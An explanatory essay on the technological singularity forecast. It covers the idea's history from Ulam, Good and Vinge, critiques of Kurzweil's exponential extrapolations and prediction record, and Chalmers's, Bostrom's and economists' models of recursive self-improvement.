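# The technological singularity as a forecast: self-improving machines, their understanding of human needs, and the critics

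## What the singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a forecast that people will soon build machines that can improve on their own design, and that progress driven by those machines will then become too fast for people to follow. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Its best-known advocate today, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive by 2045. Some advocates, Kurzweil above all, also claim that these machines will understand people well enough to foresee their needs. This second claim has a different history and requires different evidence, and either claim could be true without the other.

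### How the idea took shape

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, because its value goes to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam's obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had before. He described the conversation in a single sentence of a long memoir and did not record which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention thinking machines, and it comes straight after a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

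The idea that machines would surpass people arose separately. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would go from man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could program itself. Alan Turing argued in the same year that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

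The classic statement came fourteen years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British statistician, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

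Three current terms come from this passage. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An intelligence explosion is the dramatic speed-up that this loop might cause. The loop can exist without an explosion, such as when each round of improvement yields less than the last.

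The loop can also run through hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought describes how AI could improve its own software, improve chip technology, or take over chip production. The last two would increase compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Forethought thinks the software loop will probably be automated first and expects it to have the shortest delays, because each round requires training a new model, whereas expanding chip production requires building factories.

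Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with ultraintelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) objected that von Neumann had apparently still been thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He was also more pessimistic than Good about controlling an ultraintelligent machine, writing that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

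Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity did not occur. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity is Near*, redefined the singularity from an event to a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Good had written of human intelligence being left far behind, but Kurzweil expects people to avoid this by merging with the machines. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expects them to combine the brain's knowledge, skills and quirks with the power of computers.

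### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All of these writers expected progress to speed up, but that can mean either exponential or hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so it always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth end up far apart even when they start at the same size and rate. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and both initially grow at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The exponential quantity keeps that rate, so dx/dt = 0.5x and its size after t years is e^(0.5t). The hyperbolic quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so dx/dt = 0.5x² and its size after t years is 1/(1 − 0.5t).

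After one year, the exponential is at about 1.6 and the hyperbola at 2, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. After 1.9 years, the exponential is at about 2.6 and the hyperbola at 20. At two years, the formula for the hyperbola divides by zero. The curves diverge because the exponential takes about 1.4 years for every doubling, while each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. Its first doubling takes a year, the next half a year and the third a quarter, so any number of doublings fits within two years.

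No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits past data can show at most that some part of the model must fail before the date when the curve becomes infinite. Vinge similarly describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". An exponential curve has no such point. Someone who argues from exponential trends, as Kurzweil does in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, can still forecast enormous change, but has to choose a threshold in order to date the singularity.

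### Three versions of the forecast

By the 2000s the word covered several theories at once. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. (He credited Vinge with coining the word, although Ulam had printed it 35 years before Vinge's essay.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky called one school of singularity thinking Accelerating Change and put Ray Kurzweil in it. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the future will bring more of it than the recent past suggests. The strong form of the claim adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

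Vinge's school is called the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future produced by smarter minds will differ in kind. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

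Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, which holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form of this claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecaster contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by predicting what superhuman minds will achieve. He also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress should outpace the old curve once thinking runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.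 These two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The Intelligence Explosion claim predicts a rapid rise to superintelligence, which is already a substantial prediction about a future that the Event Horizon claim holds to be unpredictable.

Absolute unpredictability looks like the weakest of the three strong claims, because people can predict an outcome fairly well without knowing the steps that lead to it. Someone who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move, for example, can still be fairly sure that it will beat them.

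Decades of smooth exponential improvement in computer chips are good evidence for Accelerating Change, but little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, which would appear as a break from that curve.

### The predicted dates

| Forecaster | What is to happen | When | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, leading to an intelligence explosion | Before 2000 | "More probable than not" |
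| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Would be surprised by a date outside the range |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI at human level | By 2029 | A fixed date |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | A fixed date |

Good's date passed without such a machine. He had claimed only better-than-even odds, so the miss counts against his timing more than against his argument. Vinge's range ends in about four years. He deliberately named calendar years after the writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years.

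Kurzweil's dates, by contrast, have not changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported the year 2045 when the book came out. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quoted him on both dates, and he repeated them in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. This consistency does not show that his forecasts are accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* records that Kurzweil put his own success rate at 86 per cent in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower.

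The criterion for success in 2029 is less fixed than the year. He described the milestone to Galeon and Reedy as an AI that passes a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a different wording, in which AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". A system could pass the Turing test and still fall far short of the second criterion.

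The sixteen years Kurzweil puts between human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 are harder to explain. Vinge defines the singularity as starting when greater-than-human intelligence appears, which should not take sixteen years once machines match people. Kurzweil chose 2045 because that is when he expects the hardware produced to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing obvious happens at that number, and that the changes he predicts for the early 2030s would already seem profound and disruptive. The objection is fair, since he takes the date from an exponential curve, which has no natural threshold. A looser definition allows an even earlier date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way.

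### The separate claim about human needs

These dates do not cover whether machines will know what people need. Neither Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine nor Vinge's definition of the singularity includes the claim that they will.

Good wanted his machine to be skilled with language and meaning, mainly so that a human instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. That skill amounts to understanding what people say. He named docility as a condition for a good outcome but did not predict that the machine would be docile.

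In an aside, Vinge imagined a willing slave of vast ability that could "satisfy your every safe wish (whatever that means)". He was describing the dream of robots with rules of good conduct built into their minds, which he did not expect to come true. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

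Even Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace and depth of change. The idea that machines will anticipate human needs may fit his picture of people and machines merging better than it fits Good's or Vinge's, but it still needs its own argument. A machine could improve itself very quickly without understanding what is good for anyone, and a care assistant with modest software that never improves itself might understand this very well.

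"What people need" is also too vague to test as it stands, because it could mean what a person asks for (a request), what they would choose (a preference), or what they are harmed by lacking (a need).

Suppose a man who has been thirsty for weeks asks for a large bottle of cola in a shop. Cola is his request. He would have chosen lemonade if he had noticed it, so lemonade is his preference. But his thirst comes from undiagnosed diabetes, so he needs a blood test and treatment, and either drink will make him worse.

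The shopkeeper learns the request by listening. She could learn the preference by watching what he buys over a month when he can see the whole shelf. The need is harder to learn. The number of bottles he buys might give her a hint, if she noticed it and knew what it can mean, but his purchases look much the same as those of a man who simply likes sweet drinks.

Anticipation, which means acting on what a person will want or need before being asked, can likewise satisfy a want without meeting a need. If a customer who needs a doctor comes in for lemonade, a shopkeeper who already has it on the counter has anticipated what the customer wants, but the customer still needs a doctor.

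## Kurzweil's extrapolation from technological trends

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending measured trends, above all the falling price of computing. He attributes these trends to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He infers from this law when computers will match the brain's computing power, and uses that date to infer when machines will match people.

### The law of accelerating returns

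People use their best tools to make better ones, so each generation of technology speeds up work on the next. Kurzweil finds the same feedback in biological evolution, where the appearance of DNA allowed faster evolutionary experiments, and he regards technology as a continuation of that evolution. Investment adds a second feedback, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises.

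No single method can grow exponentially for ever. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gives the example of vacuum tubes. When engineers in the 1950s could no longer make them smaller and cheaper, researchers came under pressure to find a replacement, and transistors started a new S-curve. He claims that growth across the whole chain of S-curves stays exponential, or faster, even though each curve flattens.

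Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth gives a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. The speed $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

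*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity is Near*, gives the formula that Kurzweil fitted to these data:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. The growth is doubly exponential, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially. The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000 and 10^16 (ten million billion) for 2023, when S would be doubling about every eleven months.

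The upward bend affects his later dates more than his earlier ones. If S had kept the growth rate that the formula gives for 2000, it would reach 10^16 in about 2026, three years later than under the formula. It would reach 10^26, Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together, in the mid-2060s instead of 2049.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that his law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology". By 2010 he had restricted it to information technologies, on the grounds that computing, storing or sending a bit takes almost no resources. When critics asked why nobody sold eight-blade razors, given how quickly one blade had become four, he replied that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". The narrower law is more plausible, but the word "yet" makes it hard to test, because he can always say that a technology that fails to improve exponentially is not yet an information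 technology.

### Why the curve never reaches infinity

In Kurzweil's basic model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially. He then adds exponentially growing spending on computing, which makes the growth doubly exponential. The resulting curve becomes extremely steep but has a finite value at every date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical one, despite the name.

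The appendix also considers the equation dW/dt = W², under which knowledge W would grow hyperbolically to infinity. Kurzweil rejected this partly because the data looked doubly exponential to him and partly because matter and energy are apparently finite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes him making the second point in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil found it hard to explain how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

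Kurzweil preferred a growth rate that includes the term W log W, which he justified by analogy with a network. When the internet doubles in size, each user gets more out of it, but not twice as much. He assumed that the value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. This growth is doubly exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord confirms the mathematics, but points out that W log W lies in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Even mild diminishing returns to research could push growth out of that range.

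Doubly exponential growth also cannot continue indefinitely in a finite world, since it would pass any physical limit soon enough. Kurzweil accepts this. In 2001 he expected the limits to matter within a couple of centuries, but by 2010 he calculated that people would reach them late in the 21st century. Economic limits may come sooner, because the second exponential in his model comes from spending on computing, which cannot outgrow the economy forever.

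### From computing power to human-level AI

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used a rounder figure of 10^16 for imitating what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. He argued that errors in these estimates hardly matter, and under his formula he is right, because raising the requirement a thousandfold only delays the year when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing from 2023 to about 2031.

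Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He predicted a supercomputer with 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2009, and in his 2010 review he pointed to IBM's Sequoia, which was due to reach that speed in 2012. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy was further off. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that went on sale in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard-precision operations per second, according to the company's specifications. At that price, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13, roughly two hundred times less than the formula predicts for 2023. Kurzweil had assumed a less demanding kind of calculation than ordinary arithmetic. Counting the low-precision operations that AI systems use narrows the gap but does not close it.

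Kurzweil calls adequate hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine mind and says that the software is even more important. He expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail, modelling it region by region and copying its methods. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that this confuses data with insight, because the data may grow exponentially while understanding grows only linearly. Today's language models support part of each view. Their developers succeeded by training large networks on text, without waiting for the model of the brain that Kurzweil expected them to need. His broader prediction, that cheap computing would make capable AI possible, has held up much better.

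Kurzweil thinks a machine that reaches human level will necessarily go far beyond it, because computers can copy what they learn to billions of others. A person who learns French, by contrast, cannot pass the skill on to a friend in seconds.

### The milestone chart and its critics

The computing data cover only about a century, so Kurzweil also plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer to show that acceleration is far older. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, and both are logarithmic. The points fall near a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The first steps of life, for example, took billions of years, whereas *Homo sapiens* developed in a few hundred thousand.

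The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the milestones arbitrarily. Someone who wants a smooth acceleration can get one by counting the evolution of all insects as one event and the telephone and the radio as two. Kurzweil had already partly answered this objection in *The Singularity is Near*, where he plotted milestones from 15 lists drawn up by other people, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points again fell near a straight line. This shows that he did not invent the pattern, but it does not remove the bias that worried Myers. The people who drew up the lists all live in the same era and know recent history best, so they could all crowd their milestones towards the present without consulting one another.

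Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a different problem on his blog, The Technium. He argued that such a chart always places the singularity at the time someone draws it. Suppose the chart shows events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of that event's age, so the points form a straight line ending at the present. A historian in 1900 who chose events 100 and 10 years before her own time would have drawn the same line, but ending in 1900.

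Kurzweil can reply that he takes the year 2045 from the computing curve, not from this chart. Objections to the chart then don't affect the date, but the milestones also give it no independent support.

Taken literally, Kurzweil's chart also shows the kind of growth he rejected, in which the rate of change becomes infinite at a finite date. If the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, infinitely many milestones must happen before that date, and the rate of change follows a hyperbola. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, accordingly credits Kurzweil with being among the first to arrange these events along a curve with a mathematical singularity.

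Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, accepts a series of milestones but disputes that it follows an exponential curve. He compiled his own series from 13 sources, including himself, and argues that growth in nature is typically logistic, following an S-curve up to a ceiling. A logistic curve is very hard to tell from an exponential in its early stages. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, it still has 99 per cent of its initial growth rate, and the rate falls to half its initial value only at half the ceiling. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis estimated that the technological curve peaked around 1990.

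Kurzweil's theory allows for individual technologies levelling off, since it treats growth as a series of S-curves that replace one another. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, agrees that the curves replace one another but says that slow periods separate them. Kurzweil himself points out such pauses in two of his charts, where growth levels off before a new method revives it. The computing data support Kurzweil, though, because growth in computing sped up over the century even as one technology replaced another four times.

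The milestones are harder to judge. Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he looked back after twenty years and could see none of the milestones that the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and he thinks it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

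The failed predictions count against an exponential trend in milestones, but Myers's complaint applies to Modis as well, because someone else might choose the smartphone for 2008, or the deep-learning systems of the 2010s, and the exponential would fit better. Modis expects a milestone in AI only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, but they disagree much more about what comes afterwards.

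The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that, even if the growth is exponential, it has no "knee", the point at which Kurzweil says the curve turns sharply upwards. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, because moving ten years along it has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis. The apparent knee therefore depends on the scale chosen for the graph.

An exponential curve has no inherent "knee" where growth suddenly takes off. Kurzweil concedes this when he writes that the growth rates stay finite and that the rupture exists only from the perspective of today's humans. He illustrates the knee with a story about an emperor who promises one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The doubling continues unchanged across the board, but about halfway, the amounts start to matter to an emperor with a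 finite supply of rice. A knee in this sense is the point where growth overtakes some fixed human limit, and someone has to choose that limit, as with the threshold for 2045.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind about how close AI is to rivalling the human mind. He had long thought it was very far off, but in a 2023 interview he said that recent systems had shaken some of his core beliefs and that AI might soon surpass people. This change does not affect his point about exponentials.

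### How his dated predictions scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail for other people to check. In a 2010 review, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86 per cent. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) quotes a note from the start of that year in which Kurzweil claimed success for 102 of 108 predictions, or 94 per cent.

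Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited the volunteers through Reddit and LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Nine of them completed 531 assessments, working through the statements in random order and rating each on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, chose which statements to assess and rated them more harshly.

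Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12 per cent true and another 12 per cent weakly true. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These five were about virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

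| Predictions for | Assessor | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers (*Assessing Kurzweil*) | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers (*Assessing Kurzweil*) | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers (Slashdot) | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all assessments, and the last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

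Late predictions explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's and the volunteers' scores for 2009. Kurzweil called 12 predictions essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a year or two, but the volunteers also allowed him until 2011. Without those 12, he would still have given himself 78 per cent.

The wording of the predictions explains much more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" and marked this correct because people carried computers in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their blouses. He also marked as correct the prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, after counting cameras and music players as computers. To defend his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, he pointed to image sensors and some other products. IEEE Spectrum called such chips a niche product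 and cited a forecast that even in 2015 they would make up only about 6 per cent of the semiconductor market outside memory.

Armstrong ruled out this kind of generosity. In the instructions that accompany *Assessing Kurzweil*, he told volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. That is the better test, because a reader in 1999 had only the ordinary meaning of the words to go on. The scores are still inexact, because the volunteers came from two online forums and some may not have known about products that already existed. Kurzweil, in turn, may have overestimated how widespread new products were.

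The scores also depend on how the assessor divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, scoring 50 per cent for what is arguably one wrong prediction. An assessor who requires every part of a compound prediction to be right will give a much lower score than one who marks it sentence by sentence.

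These percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. Armstrong considered even 30 per cent much better than chance, but he had no other forecaster's predictions to compare with Kurzweil's. IEEE Spectrum gives a reason to be cautious about the famous successes. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use online networks for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

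### The 2029 date

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and still derived them from the law of accelerating returns. His record suggests that his predictions tend to be too early. Readers of the 2019 results proposed two corrections. If he is always ten years too early, human-level AI should arrive in 2039. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 become sixty, which moves the date to 2059.

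Kurzweil's accuracy varied by field, which is a good reason not to apply either correction mechanically. One reader who looked back in 2020 noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For instance, he had expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in computer chips by 2019, which did not happen, while his forecasts of speech recognition and machine translation came true at about the time he had predicted. This pattern is odd for someone whose theory rests on hardware, but it makes a forecast about AI more credible.

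Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules the two men negotiated. He accepts that he would lose if a machine first passed in 2033, but says his vision of the future would still have been "essentially correct", a phrase he is fond of. A few years' delay would matter little to someone who thought the milestone was centuries away. It matters more now, because forecasts made in 2026 fall on both sides of 2029, and much of their spread comes from how strictly each forecaster defines human-level AI.

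## The argument that self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns what happens when a machine that can do AI research designs its successor. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, it does not rely on extending existing trends. I. J. Good put the argument in words in 1965. Later writers turned it into equations, which make it easier to see what runaway progress would require.

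### Good's argument in steps

The passage in which Good predicted an intelligence explosion contains a short argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, which produces an intelligence explosion.

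The first step is a definition and the third follows from the first two, so the fourth is the doubtful one. The third step establishes only that the machine designs better machines than people do. To start the loop, it has to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap by pointing out that people built the first machine. If that machine can design something better than the best that people can design, it can design something better than itself.

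This reasoning supports only one round of improvement, though. The second machine had a superhuman designer, so being better than every human designer no longer guarantees that it can design a better machine than itself. Continued improvement requires a further claim about how design ability rises with intelligence. Good did not supply one, and he left open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. He also declined to guess what principles the ultraintelligent designers of later machines would come up with.

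### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguishes three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
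2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much more cautious than Kurzweil's. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on could stop them.

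For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

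The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, because simulating the same brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. With a learning algorithm, though, developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from learning algorithms, so this premise looks stronger now than when Chalmers wrote.

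The third premise is the intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a chain of machines, each creating one significantly more intelligent than itself. The chain continues if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, a claim he calls the proportionality thesis.

If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence on some scale, and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the chain reaches AI++ in 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a chain in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. That chain can continue for ever without rising more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

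Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is that Alan Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. One famous success is thin evidence, since plenty of people about as able as Turing designed nothing comparable. Thorstad argues directly against the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

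Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the thesis can hold on one scale and fail on another. If each machine scores twice as high as the last on some scale, its score on the logarithm of that scale rises by only a fixed amount, which is a smaller percentage each time. Chalmers suggests dropping general intelligence from the argument, which needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming.

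An explosion in programming ability would interest most people only if other abilities rose with it. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the ability to do science would rise than that the ability to be happy would. The claim that machines will foresee human needs raises the same question of whether that ability would rise with programming ability. Chalmers allows that machines that are superb designers could build other systems with the abilities they lack. The designers would still need the goal of building such systems and a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

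Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation. People, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build anything more intelligent. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they doubted that the American government would try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

### Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's "soon after" could mean anything up to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked more closely at the speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His formula, as Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets it out, is:

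rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply all the effort, but the system contributes more of it as it improves. If its contribution is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

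Benthall, a critic of Bostrom, works through a case in which recalcitrance also rises with intelligence. This could happen if a system finds the easy improvements first and must search longer for each new one. Once intelligence is high, doubling it roughly doubles both effort and recalcitrance, so their ratio hardly changes and intelligence rises by about the same amount each year. A system that went from 1 to 2 in its first year and kept adding 1 a year would be at 11 after ten years. With exponential growth, it would have doubled every year and reached 1,024.

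Benthall's complaint that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance is a little unfair. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes a passage where Bostrom describes a curve that reaches infinity after 18 months, then immediately adds that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". That curve also requires a stronger assumption than exponential growth does, because with constant recalcitrance, intelligence can reach infinity by a finite date only if optimisation power grows more than proportionally with intelligence.

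Bostrom offered his equations as illustrations, and nobody has units for any of the three quantities. He still thought it likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and years. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of the book, found the case for such speed weak. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly because a new system might find spare hardware and a large amount of existing content, but it could benefit from these only once. The participant concluded that the argument had to rest on an enormous increase in optimisation power.

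### Deriving the growth equation

Economists already had a formula for how research effort turns into progress, with quantities they could try to estimate from data. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. In the version that Ord gives, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the formula, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures each researcher's productivity. When economists apply it to AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as systems need less compute to reach a given level of capability.

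The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way, and some make the same discovery. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 1, this rate halves every time A doubles, so steady exponential growth takes more and more researchers. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of people.

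For efficiency to grow at a constant rate, L^λ must grow in proportion to A^β, which means that A grows in proportion to L^(λ/β). A one per cent increase in the number of researchers then raises efficiency by λ/β per cent in the long run. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is then the compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

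dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the amount of compute stays the same, δ × C^λ is constant, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p equals 1, hyperbolic if p is greater than 1, and slower than exponential if p is less than 1.

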